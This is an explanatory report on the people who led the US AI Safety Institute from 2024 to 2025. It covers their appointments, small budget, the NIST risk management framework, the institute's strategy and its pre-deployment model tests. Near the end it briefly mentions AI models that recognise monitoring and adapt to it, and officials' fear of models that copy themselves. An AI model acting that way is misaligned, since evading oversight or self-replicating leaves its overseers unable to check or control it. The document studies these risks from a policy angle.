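# The senior leaders who worked under the director of the US AI Safety Institute, 2024–2025

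## Who led the US AI Safety Institute besides its director, and how was the team put together?

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a small US government office that tested advanced AI models and wrote voluntary guidance on AI safety. It operated under that name from 2024 until June 2025 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Elizabeth Kelly directed it for its first year. In February and April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named six other senior people: Elham Tabassi, Paul Christiano, Adam Russell, Mara Quintero Campbell, Rob Reich and Mark Latonero.

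### Origins and legal standing

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 and gave NIST much of the work of carrying it out. VentureBeat reported that NIST was to start an initiative for evaluating AI capabilities and write guidelines on several subjects, including red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. Days after the order, Vice President Kamala Harris went to the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and announced that the United States would set up a safety institute. The British government had just announced its own.

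NIST is not a regulator, and the institute could not make rules or stop a company from releasing a model, though it could inform the people who might make rules. Its access to models also depended on companies' goodwill. In 2023 the White House had negotiated voluntary commitments on testing and safety with leading AI companies. The commitments had no legal force, but under them the companies would let the government examine their newest models before release. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, listed the dangers that most concerned officials: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could copy themselves without human help.

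The institute's main job was to design and run evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it may take place before the model's release. The institute later reached specific agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for such early testing, as Insurance Journal reported in *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). As far as Reich knew, no company had withdrawn from the voluntary arrangement by 17 January 2025, his last day in the job. The staff worried that people would mistake a test for a certificate of safety, since they looked only at a narrow range of risks.

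Opinions differed on whether NIST was the right home for the institute. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that placing it there was a good sign. She called NIST's people "the adults in the room" and said they were career employees who did not depend on whoever held power. The renamings of 2025 and 2026 suggest that this protection had limits. Some lawmakers from both parties on the House Science Committee were less trusting. In December 2023 they had written to NIST to complain that it had announced no competitive process for research grants connected with the institute. They also thought that findings in AI safety research were often "self-referential" and lacked enough outside criticism.

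### The two rounds of appointments

Raimondo named Kelly and Tabassi on 7 February 2024, in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The other five followed on 16 April, the date on NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The duties listed for those five come from the Commerce Department's longer version of that announcement. ExecutiveGov reported Kelly's duties, and Time gave Tabassi's post in a NIST laboratory. The entry for Tabassi's duty follows Tabassi's own statement on the day of the February announcement.

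| Person | Title | Previous post | Assigned duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 February 2024** | | | |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Special assistant to the president for economic policy | Oversee the institute and coordinate with other federal work on AI |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST's chief AI adviser; associate director for emerging technologies in its Information Technology Laboratory | Develop guidelines and standards for AI measurement |
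| **16 April 2024** | | | |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | Design and run tests of frontier models, above all for dangers to national security |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Director of the AI division at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute | Shape the institute's vision and strategy and explain them to the public |
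| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Deputy chief operating officer, Economic Development Administration | Run operations and coordinate staff and decisions |
| Rob Reich | Senior advisor | Professor of political science, Stanford University | Advise the institute and lead its dealings with civil society groups |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director, National AI Initiative Office, White House | Lead cooperation with other governments and with standards bodies |

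Four of the seven moved from one federal job to another. Kelly and Latonero came from the White House, Tabassi was already at NIST, and Campbell worked elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Christiano, Russell and Reich came from outside the government, though Russell had earlier spent more than a decade in government research agencies. The team therefore drew less on universities and the AI industry than the publicity around the April hires might suggest.

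### Borrowed staff and a small budget

Stanford lent Reich to the Commerce Department, where he worked full time from April 2024 to January 2025, during what would have been a sabbatical. He has said that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Federal agencies usually arrange such loans through IPA assignments, named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The agency and a university or nonprofit sign an agreement for a fixed term, normally up to two years, and decide who pays the salary. The employee then returns to their old job when the term ends. Reich said that even he, a political scientist, found it strange that American law lets outside bodies pay for people to become full-time federal employees, and that foreigners are often mystified by it.

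This arrangement lets an institute with hardly any money bring in a senior person without having to fund a senior salary, but the person has commitments elsewhere. In January 2025, Reich seriously considered staying on, but he had his own projects to finish before returning to Stanford that September, and he could not tell what would happen to the institute.

The institute also drew on outsiders through the AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST invited organizations to join and contribute expertise on subjects such as red-teaming and data documentation. VentureBeat found that the consortium agreement included a membership fee of $1,000 a year.

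Reich told his audience that the institute "never was congressionally authorized or funded" and that the Commerce Department had to build the team out of "couch change" in its budget. He is right about authorization, because Congress never passed a law creating US AISI and setting its duties. Congress can appropriate money for a body separately. In 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still listed a law codifying the successor body's role among the reforms under discussion.

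Reich's statement is too strong on funding, though. It was fair in February 2024, when Chowdhury called the institute an "unfunded mandate" and a request from senators for $10 million was still pending. A month later, Senate Democrats announced that the 2024 spending bill for Commerce, Justice and Science included "up to $10 million" to establish the institute. *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a joint statement by two Republican and two Democratic senators published by Senator Todd Young's office, showed that the money had support in both parties. Biden then signed the whole $460 billion package, Ripon Advance reported. All of this happened in March, before Reich started work.

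The words "up to" may explain part of the discrepancy, because they allowed NIST to spend less than $10 million. If the money also had to come out of NIST's general budget rather than add to it, it might well have seemed like very little to someone inside the institute. In any case, the sum was small. It was well under one percent of NIST's annual budget of just over $1.6 billion, and in April 2024 NIST was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out key parts of the executive order, according to Axios. Funding has not improved much since. Transformer put the successor's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund.

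The institute's staff was small. Reich thought he was roughly the fifth person to join, in April 2024. At a team retreat that summer, when a batch of new people was starting, he counted 20 to 25 people. NIST as a whole had about 3,400 employees.

### Mara Quintero Campbell

Campbell's job was to turn five people into a working office. She has a bachelor's degree in political science from Bard College and a law degree from American University. Her first listed federal post was at the Inter-American Foundation, a small government agency that funds community development in Latin America and the Caribbean. She was associate general counsel there and, for a time, acting general counsel.

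From there she went to the Economic Development Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that makes grants to help regional economies. As deputy chief operating officer, she managed internal operations for 300 staff across headquarters and six regional offices. She also ran major projects, including the agency's response to COVID and its programs under two large spending laws, the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 (pandemic relief) and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and supports research and regional technology programs. This gave her experience getting new federal programs running quickly in the same department that was now starting an AI institute, although the work itself did not involve AI.

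Campbell was both chief of staff and acting, or provisional, chief operating officer at US AISI. The Commerce Department made her responsible for the design, execution and oversight of the institute's operations, and described her chief of staff role as coordinating staff and decision-making. The institute grew from about five people to 20 or more while she was there, so much of the hiring and onboarding presumably passed through her office, though no published account describes how she handled it.

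It is also unclear how long she stayed. Her NIST staff page, *Mara Quintero Campbell* (2024), dates from 22 March 2024, more than three weeks before Raimondo announced the appointment. NIST last updated the page on 27 June 2025 but kept her old title and the institute's former name, so the page is poor evidence that she was still there. There appears to be no public record of a later post or of any remarks by her on AI, under either Mara Campbell or Mara Quintero Campbell.

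### Mark Latonero and the International Network

Latonero had worked in areas close to the institute's subject for longer. He earned a doctorate at the University of Southern California on the social impact of new technologies and did postdoctoral research at the London School of Economics. He advised the UN Secretary-General's executive office, the UN human rights office, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. At NIST he was senior policy advisor for AI and international cooperation and worked on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the agency's voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. He then became deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinated federal work on AI from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There he helped lead work on international AI policy, including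 the international side of Biden's executive order.

His job at US AISI was to align countries' guidance, testing and standards, and to build partnerships with other governments' institutes, international organizations and standards bodies. The Commerce Department already had "a global scientific network for AI safety" in mind when it appointed him. Alignment matters because companies sell the same models in many countries, and test results are hard to compare if each government uses its own methods.

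About five weeks after Latonero's appointment, Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the AI summit in Seoul, according to NIST. The Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. The network's ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It aimed to advance the science of AI safety and spread its methods among governments. Some countries were already doing some of this in pairs. For instance, the American and British institutes jointly evaluated a model before its release, according to NIST.

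China was not a member of the network, and Reich has described the choice behind that. The network could be based on democracy and human rights, which would limit it to like-minded allies and exclude China. Or it could be based on science, on the ground that every country has an interest in averting the worst risks, and admit any government that wanted to take part. A third option was to leave the principle vague and postpone the decision. Reich saw good arguments for both principles. His own sympathies lay with scientific public bodies that keep some distance from partisan politics, both at home and abroad.

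An audience member pressed him on whether two separate sets of professional standards might develop if only democracies joined, making an arms race more likely. Reich agreed that the worry was real and had no official remedy to offer. He thought that if governments could not discuss AI safety as a scientific matter, people outside government would have to create places where scientists could.

It is hard to judge how much of the network was Latonero's own work, because the plan came from people above him and Reich says he also helped with the launch. The network has outlasted the institute, at least in some form. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, without the word "safety".

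### What became of the institute

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked several of Biden's executive orders that month. Reich had left three days before the inauguration, and Kelly left on 5 February. A few others also left, by their own choice as far as Reich knew, but most of the staff were still at work in March. The institute had no part in the Paris AI summit in February, and by late May the administration was planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In early June the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had flourished "under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported. The center stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025)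 told its advisory committee on 10 June, and became industry's main point of contact in government for testing AI systems. It has since changed its name again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. Much of its work is similar to the institute's, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its international role is very different from Latonero's, since it is now to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". NIST gives no date for the second renaming, but it probably happened in the days or weeks after 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers agencies' websites, reports and policy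 documents, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By the following afternoon, NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (first published in 2017). NIST was still using the name CAISI when it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, but its newest notices, including one inviting comments until February 2027, use CAISSI.

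## What did Elham Tabassi bring to the institute, and how does Tabassi think AI risk should be managed?

Tabassi was the only one of the seven leaders who came straight from another job at NIST. She had worked there since 1999 and had led the writing of the AI RMF, so the institute started with an existing method for managing AI risk and someone who could explain it. She has also been more open than most about how hard it is to tell whether the method works, which is one of its weak points.

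### From fingerprints to AI

Tabassi grew up in Iran during revolution and war, and studied electrical engineering at Sharif University of Technology. She moved to the United States in 1994 for graduate study and earned a master's degree at Santa Clara University. According to her biography at Brookings, the think tank where she now works, she joined NIST as a bench scientist. She worked on machine learning and computer vision, mainly for biometrics, the recognition of people by physical features such as faces and fingerprints.

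Tabassi's best-known technical work is NIST Fingerprint Image Quality (NFIQ), software that predicts how useful a fingerprint image will be to a computer matching system. The first version, from 2004, sorted images into five grades, from 1 (best) to 5. Its successor, NFIQ 2, gives a score from 0 to 100. A dry finger or a dirty scanner can produce an image with too little detail, and the system may then fail to recognize someone whose prints are already on file. An agency that sees a low score at once can retake the print while the person is still there. It can also identify scanners or offices that keep producing bad images. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have both used NFIQ, according to a 2023 TIME profile and interview, and it became an international standard. Tabassi later found that it is much harder in AI to establish this kind of link between a test result and what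 happens in actual use.

Tabassi moved into AI policy in 2018 and 2019. Many companies and governments had by then published principles for ethical AI, and NIST was holding a competition to choose a plan for its own AI program. Tabassi proposed breaking principles such as fairness and accountability into parts engineers could define and test. Her team began research on security and bias. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress then told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Tabassi led that work as chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Over 18 months, her team held three workshops, published drafts and heard from more than 240 organizations. NIST released version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023.

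### How the AI Risk Management Framework works

Tabassi explained the framework in April 2023 on a law firm's podcast, Wiley Connected's *AI Risk Management* (2023). It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Since consequences can be good or bad, managing risk includes pursuing AI's benefits as well as avoiding its harms. In a May 2024 interview, Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024), she added that an organization should also count the risk of not using AI. On this view, a hospital that turns down a good diagnostic tool is taking a risk too.

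The framework then lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Some of these terms have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. Transparency mostly means documenting the decisions people made while building and running the system. A system is explainable if an engineer can describe its inner workings, and interpretable if people can make sense of its outputs in context. If software finds a tumor in a brain scan, the patient, the technician and the doctor each need a different account of why. The term is "harmful bias" rather than "bias" because some differences in treatment are deliberate, as when car insurers charge by age.

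An organization puts this into practice through four functions. *Govern* means setting up procedures and deciding who is responsible for what. *Map* means working out what the system is for, whom it affects, which of the seven characteristics matter most and where they conflict. *Measure* means assessing and monitoring the risks, with numbers where possible. *Manage* means deciding which risks get money and attention, and planning how to respond when something goes wrong. NIST took this structure from its earlier Cybersecurity Framework, which had been popular. The functions have no fixed order, and organizations are supposed to repeat them for as long as they use the system. Each function breaks down into categories and subcategories, and a companion playbook suggests specific actions.

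NIST deliberately set no limit on acceptable risk in its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework doesn't list high-risk uses or give a figure for how safe or private a system must be. Tabassi's reason was that how much risk is acceptable depends on how the system is used.

### Face recognition on a phone and in a police search

Tabassi told TIME that using face recognition to unlock a phone carries a very different level of risk from using it to investigate a crime. She made the same comparison to the Associated Press in January 2024.

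Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A stranger who tries once to unlock a phone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting in, and the owner might lose some private data. If police compare a picture from a crime scene with a database of a million faces, and the culprit is not in it, they should expect about ten false matches, and an innocent person might be arrested. Both parts of the definition of risk, the likelihood of harm and its severity, differ between these two uses of the same software.

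The four functions would lead to different work in the two cases, roughly as follows.

| Function | Unlocking a phone | Searching for a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The manufacturer decides who deals with security flaws | The police decide who may run a search, for which crimes, and who answers for mistakes |
| Map | One owner, who chose the feature and can use a passcode instead | Everyone in the database, including people who never agreed to a search |
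| Measure | How often strangers get in and owners are locked out | False matches across the whole database, differences between racial groups, and how officers interpret a match |
| Manage | Limit the number of attempts and fall back on the passcode | Require other evidence before an arrest, keep records of searches, or give up the practice |

The example also shows a problem with letting the organization set the limit. Tabassi said that people should understand risk in each context "according to the owner of the application". That is reasonable for the phone, because the person who accepts the risk is the one who would suffer from it. In the police search, one group decides how much error to tolerate and another is harmed by the errors. Under the framework, an organization is supposed to consider the people it affects, but those people have no power to make it stop.

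### Laws, definitions and tests

Tabassi does not think voluntary guidance can replace law. She told TIME in 2023 that the right safeguards would combine "horizontal" rules, which apply to all AI, with "vertical" rules for particular sectors or uses. The horizontal rules would give everyone a common way to understand and measure risk, and the vertical rules would deal with differences like the one between the phone and the police search. She also said nobody can build a system with zero risk. The practical task is to understand the risks, rank them and decide which trade-offs to accept.

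Tabassi thinks that technical definitions need to come before enforceable laws. In the same interview, she asked what terms like "AI safety" and "accountable AI" would mean if a law referred to them. In May 2024, she said that laws require AI to be safe or not to discriminate, but don't explain how to test for either. If no standards fill that gap, courts will have to, which she wanted to avoid.

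Courts, however, have long dealt with terms as vague as "reasonable care", and they hear from people who have been harmed, who may have no seat on a standards committee. Fairness is an especially awkward case for such a committee. Tabassi herself says that it has many mathematical definitions and that views of it differ between cultures, so choosing one definition is a political decision as well as a technical one. Her point about testing is stronger, because neither a judge nor a regulator can easily enforce a limit that nobody knows how to measure. The problem remained in June 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for governing frontier AI and found that the proposal covered overriding state laws in far more detail than thresholds and methods of measurement.

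Tabassi's views on testing go back at least to September 2022, when she testified before a House subcommittee. In her written testimony, *Trustworthy AI* (Tabassi, 2022), she said that accuracy alone cannot show whether an organization should deploy a system, and that people should tolerate fewer errors when an error could do more harm. NIST's new evaluations would therefore begin by asking communities what harm a technology might do to them, then look for that harm before deployment. She also complained that efforts against bias concentrated on data and algorithms, when bias can also come from institutions or from how a person reads a computer's output and fills in what is missing. NIST planned to study this in a realistic setting, starting with decisions about credit.

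In January 2024 she told AP that AI systems "must be tested in real-world conditions", and that NIST needed social scientists and philosophers for this as well as engineers. She also wanted developers to address safety during design, and in May 2024 her model was the three-pin electric plug, which makes the right action easy and the wrong one difficult. She did not think this would slow innovation. She said that early face recognition programs failed when people looked away from the camera, and that NIST's tests helped developers by showing them where their programs failed.

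These concerns differ somewhat from those that Reich attributed to officials at the institute. When an audience member asked Tabassi in May 2024 for examples of AI risks, she mentioned harmful bias, false statements by chatbots, toxic advice, privacy and information security. Reich's list included weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The framework can accommodate both kinds of risk, but its method works best where people can observe failures and learn from them. It helps less with a disaster that has never happened, because nobody has good figures for its probability.

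### Her time as chief technology officer

Raimondo put Tabassi in charge of the institute's key technical programs, according to the Commerce Department. She was to shape research, guidance and evaluations of AI models, including advanced large language models, both at NIST and among outside researchers. Her duties overlapped with Christiano's job of testing frontier models, and it is unclear how the two divided the work.

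The best-documented work from this period is what NIST wrote under Biden's executive order. On 29 April 2024, NIST published four drafts, on risks from generative AI, secure software development, the labeling and detection of AI-made content, and international standards. The order had given it until July to finish. Tabassi confirmed in the AP interview that she had called this "an almost impossible deadline", but added that NIST was not starting from scratch. Her AI team then had little more than a dozen people.

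The draft on generative AI was a "profile", NIST's word for a version of the framework adapted to one technology or use. NIST was about to publish the framework when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it asked outside experts whether the guidance was already out of date. They thought the guidance still applied but that generative AI had some risks of its own. In June 2023 NIST opened a working group to the public, and the resulting draft described 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The final version came out in July 2024. On the day it released the drafts, NIST also announced a contest in which some teams would build programs that write human-sounding text and others would try to detect it. The best entries from each side would help improve the other side's.

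This work was at least as much NIST's as the institute's. The executive order assigned the tasks to NIST, and much of the preparation predated the institute.

It is also unclear how long Tabassi was chief technology officer, as there appears to be no public record of when she stopped. The Commerce Department still used the title on 16 April 2024, and the host of the Washington AI Network podcast used it on 7 May. Most other sources call her NIST's chief AI adviser, including the January 2025 announcement of her next job by Brookings (2025), which doesn't mention the institute. This does not prove that she gave up the post early, because she was already chief AI adviser when Raimondo appointed her, and people often used only that title. For example, Washington AI Network's *NIST’s Chief AI Advisor Elham Tabassi Discusses the U.S. Government’s AI Efforts*, an article about the same May 2024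 interview, uses only the adviser title. She held the institute title for at least three months, and at most until she left NIST for Brookings, where she started on 10 March 2025.

### Does a voluntary framework change anything?

NIST cannot make anyone use the AI RMF, and a company can say it follows the framework while changing very little. Tabassi has never had a full answer to this problem. She told TIME in 2023 that measuring the framework's effect mattered to her personally, but that it was "very difficult to measure how a voluntary tool is being used". NIST depended on organizations to report back. She cited Microsoft, which said it had aligned its internal practices with the framework, and the Department of Labor, which was writing its own profile.

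That is evidence of adoption but little evidence of results, because Microsoft was describing its own conduct and nobody knows what it would have done without the framework. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a later NIST proposal for evaluating AI standards in general, which people often develop without any formal way to measure adoption. NIST suggested setting out a "theory of change", an account of how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits, so that researchers can check whether it does.

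The best reply to the objection is that voluntary guidance can gain legal force later. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, gives a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. Companies in Texas therefore have a legal reason to follow guidance that NIST cannot enforce. This fits Tabassi's idea that standards supply the detail behind general laws, but it is not evidence that companies that follow the profile cause less harm.

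The framework has also lost some political support. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise it and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision could leave the definition of risk and the four functions intact, but it would narrow the social side of the framework, which Tabassi had spent years defending as part of the technical work. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, finds a broader shift among policymakers in several countries from an approach centered on harm toward one that emphasizes productivity and innovation. NIST had already planned to revise the framework every three to five years, which means between January 2026 and January 2028. It is unclear how far the work has progressed.

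### Tabassi's work at Brookings

Tabassi now directs the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at Brookings. One of her first large projects there dealt with another voluntary scheme, the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 countries set up that process in 2023. Since February 2025, AI companies have been able to use the framework to answer 39 questions about how they handle risk, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes their answers.

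For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), Tabassi and nine co-authors read all 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and held interviews. Companies told them that writing a report was useful internally, but the reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and companies were unsure what to describe. Thirteen reports covered the whole company, 10 mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Tabassi and her co-authors wanted a clearer audience for the reports and better checks on the information, and they doubted that public reporting alone could ensure good risk management. Tabassi was more upbeat when she opened the launch event, where she called such frameworks "a credible mechanism for demonstrating responsible AI practice" (Brookings, *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit*,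 2026). Her report supports a weaker claim, because readers have little means of verifying what a company writes.

Few companies have joined since. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from an AI policy nonprofit, listed 25 reporting organizations on 4 May 2026, one more than five months earlier. By January, 57 countries had joined a group supporting the process. Government endorsement evidently brings in few companies when participation is optional. In July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged G7 leaders to accept AI executives' offer of common standards only if the standards were enforceable and governments and civil society helped write them.

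Tabassi's other main project concerns AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps. In October 2025 Brookings, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, brought together more than 40 experts to discuss how to test agents. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, summarized the problems. An agent may behave differently each time it does the same task, so a single score leaves out a lot. The test questions may have been in its training data. Developers can tune a system to a popular test without making it any better at real work, or raise its score by using more computing power. Small errors can also build up over a long task.

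They recommend trials in realistic settings and continued monitoring after release. They also want AI researchers to borrow methods from psychology and medicine for checking whether a test measures the right thing and predicts performance in practice. NFIQ predicted performance for fingerprint images, but AI systems are harder to test this way because their behavior can change from day to day. The institute's successor at NIST faces the same difficulty, and NIST still lists the validity of AI tests among its open questions.

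The workshop paper opens with "We cannot govern what we cannot measure." This is too strong if it means that measurement has to come first. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems. A regulator can learn from those reports without a perfect test. The article also raises a harder problem for Tabassi's approach, which is what institutions should do when AI models can recognize the monitoring and adapt to it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) proposes giving continuing evaluation a basis in law instead of relying on occasional technical tests. Governments could also require records of what agents do before anyone agrees on how to score their reliability, although Tabassi and her co-authors think researchers still need to work out what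 those records should contain.

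## What strategy did Adam Russell help write, and what view of AI safety lay behind it?

Russell, the institute's chief vision officer, is a social anthropologist who spent much of his career choosing research for the government to fund. According to NIST's *Adam Russell* (2024), his role at US AISI was to shape the vision and strategy, help carry them out and explain the vision to outsiders. The main result was a strategy that Raimondo released on 21 May 2024, five weeks after she announced his appointment. He may have had longer to work on it, because NIST created his staff page on 2 March.

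### An anthropologist in government research

Russell studied anthropology at Duke University and then at Oxford, where he earned his doctorate. He joined the government in 2009 and spent about ten years as a program manager. He worked first at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky research for the intelligence agencies, and then at DARPA, its older military counterpart. A program manager at these agencies picks a hard problem, pays several teams to work on it and checks their progress.

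Much of the work he funded dealt with how to tell whether a claim about people is true. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Adam Russell* lists about half a dozen of these programs. At IARPA, he ran one on recognizing signs that a person can be trusted. It included INSTINCT, a public contest in which entrants used measurements of people's bodies and behavior to predict who would keep a promise. At DARPA, his SCORE program tried to give published social science findings a confidence score based on how likely they were to hold up if someone repeated the study.

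Another DARPA program, Ground Truth, is closer to the problems of AI testing. Some teams built simulated societies whose rules they knew, and other teams tried to work out the rules from data. DARPA could then see which research methods found the right rules. People who test AI models rarely know the right answer in advance, so they can't easily tell whether a low score means the model is harmless or the test is bad.

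After leaving DARPA, Russell was chief scientist at a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He helped launch INFER, a platform that pools people's forecasts, and the university lent him to the government to help start ARPA-H, a new agency for high-risk health research. In July 2023 he took over the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, which had more than 170 faculty, research staff and graduate students.

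According to Cohen (2023), in *Adam Russell to Lead USC Information Sciences Institute's Artificial Intelligence Division*, Russell's new colleagues gave two kinds of reasons for hiring an anthropologist. He brought a different perspective to problems that were no longer just technical, and he knew from the inside how the research agencies that provided much of the division's money worked. Russell had funded the division himself while at DARPA. Both reasons would also have applied at US AISI, a new federal body that had few staff and depended on outside researchers. It would be at least the second agency he had helped to start.

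### What Russell thought before the appointment

Russell told Cohen that he was an "apocaloptimist" about AI, extremely hopeful about its opportunities but aware of grave risks. He expected most progress to come from groups rather than lone geniuses, and he thought those groups would increasingly include smart machines.

That November, he attended the first day of the Bletchley summit, where he sat on panels about the loss of control over AI and what scientists could do about its risks. In an interview afterward with McQuiston (2023), in *Beyond ChatGPT*, he said that companies were building and deploying AI "at the speed of engineering", while safety work moved at the slower "speed of science". He said safety research had to speed up, because it might be too late to deal with some of the risks by the time they became real.

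Russell also thought that a science of AI safety should tackle both the harms AI already causes and the dangers that might come later, and he called the choice between them a "false dichotomy". That view is reasonable for a whole field but less useful to an office of 20 to 25 people, which has to decide what to test first.

Russell's main complaint was that AI safety was not yet a mature science, which he defined as one with common infrastructure, standard methods, research that confirms earlier results, and a strong underlying theory. He compared AI safety to early chemistry, when people threw things together to see what happened. The field had no "periodic table" that would let engineers design safety into a system from the start. He wanted universities to supply much of what was missing, with sociologists, economists and policy researchers working alongside computer scientists.

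The comparison is useful but can mislead. Chemists learned which substances were poisonous or explosive long before they had a periodic table, and people could act on that knowledge. Safety testing can likewise find a dangerous ability in a model before anyone has a theory of why it is there. But without a theory, testers can't say much about the next model, or about dangers that nobody thought to test for.

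### The strategy of May 2024

The strategy rests on two principles, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. The department also identified several gaps: there were no standard metrics for frontier AI, methods for testing and validating models were underdeveloped, and there was too little coordination on safety within the United States and between countries. Two months later, in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank, Kelly added that researchers did not know why models produce some of their outputs or which safeguards work best.

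The institute set itself three goals, according to the Department of Commerce:

1. Improve the scientific basis of AI safety.
2. Set out good safety practices, show how they work and spread them.
3. Support the organizations and communities that work on AI safety, and help them coordinate.

To reach its goals, the institute planned to test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks", write guidelines on evaluations and ways to reduce risk, and carry out or coordinate technical research. Kelly admitted that it was unusual for one government body to do testing, guidance and research together, but argued that each should inform the other two because so many basic questions were open.

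Several of Russell's themes from 2023 are easy to find in the strategy. The second principle is close to his call for a mature science, which he said would have, among other things, the metrics and test methods that are missing. The third goal fits his belief in collective work. His idea that the social sciences are central to AI safety is much harder to see in the published goals.

However, the resemblance is weak evidence that Russell was the source. His university says he was responsible for developing the strategy, but Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly, described it to her as "a document that you published". Kelly had helped write the executive order on AI, and she ran the institute. NIST has also worked on measurement for more than a century, so it would probably have said that safety depends on science whoever wrote the strategy.

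### What the institute had done by January 2025

While in office, Russell spoke of an "impossible mission" to foster safe AI development, according to MLex's *US AI Safety Institute aims to stay nimble, build trust, official says*. The institute had about eight months between the strategy's release and the end of the Biden administration.

The institute made its most visible progress on testing. On 29 August 2024 it announced memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). It would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. It would also suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

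The two institutes published their first joint test that November, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They tested the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards worked. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed a month later and covered the same subjects except the safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and two other federal bodies helped with the second test. Kelly had said that only a government could bring together this sort of expertise.

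The table shows each model's score beside the best score among the older models the institutes used for comparison. In the AI development test, the model had to improve another machine learning model, and 100% is the best human result.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model, November | o1 | Best older model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
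| "Apprentice" cybersecurity tasks | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| AI development | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some differences are small. On the 40 public challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 and the best older model solved 14. NIST warned that small gaps might be within the margin of error and called all the findings preliminary, because the institutes had limited time and resources. It also warned that o1 had trouble using software tools, so a better-prepared version might have scored higher.

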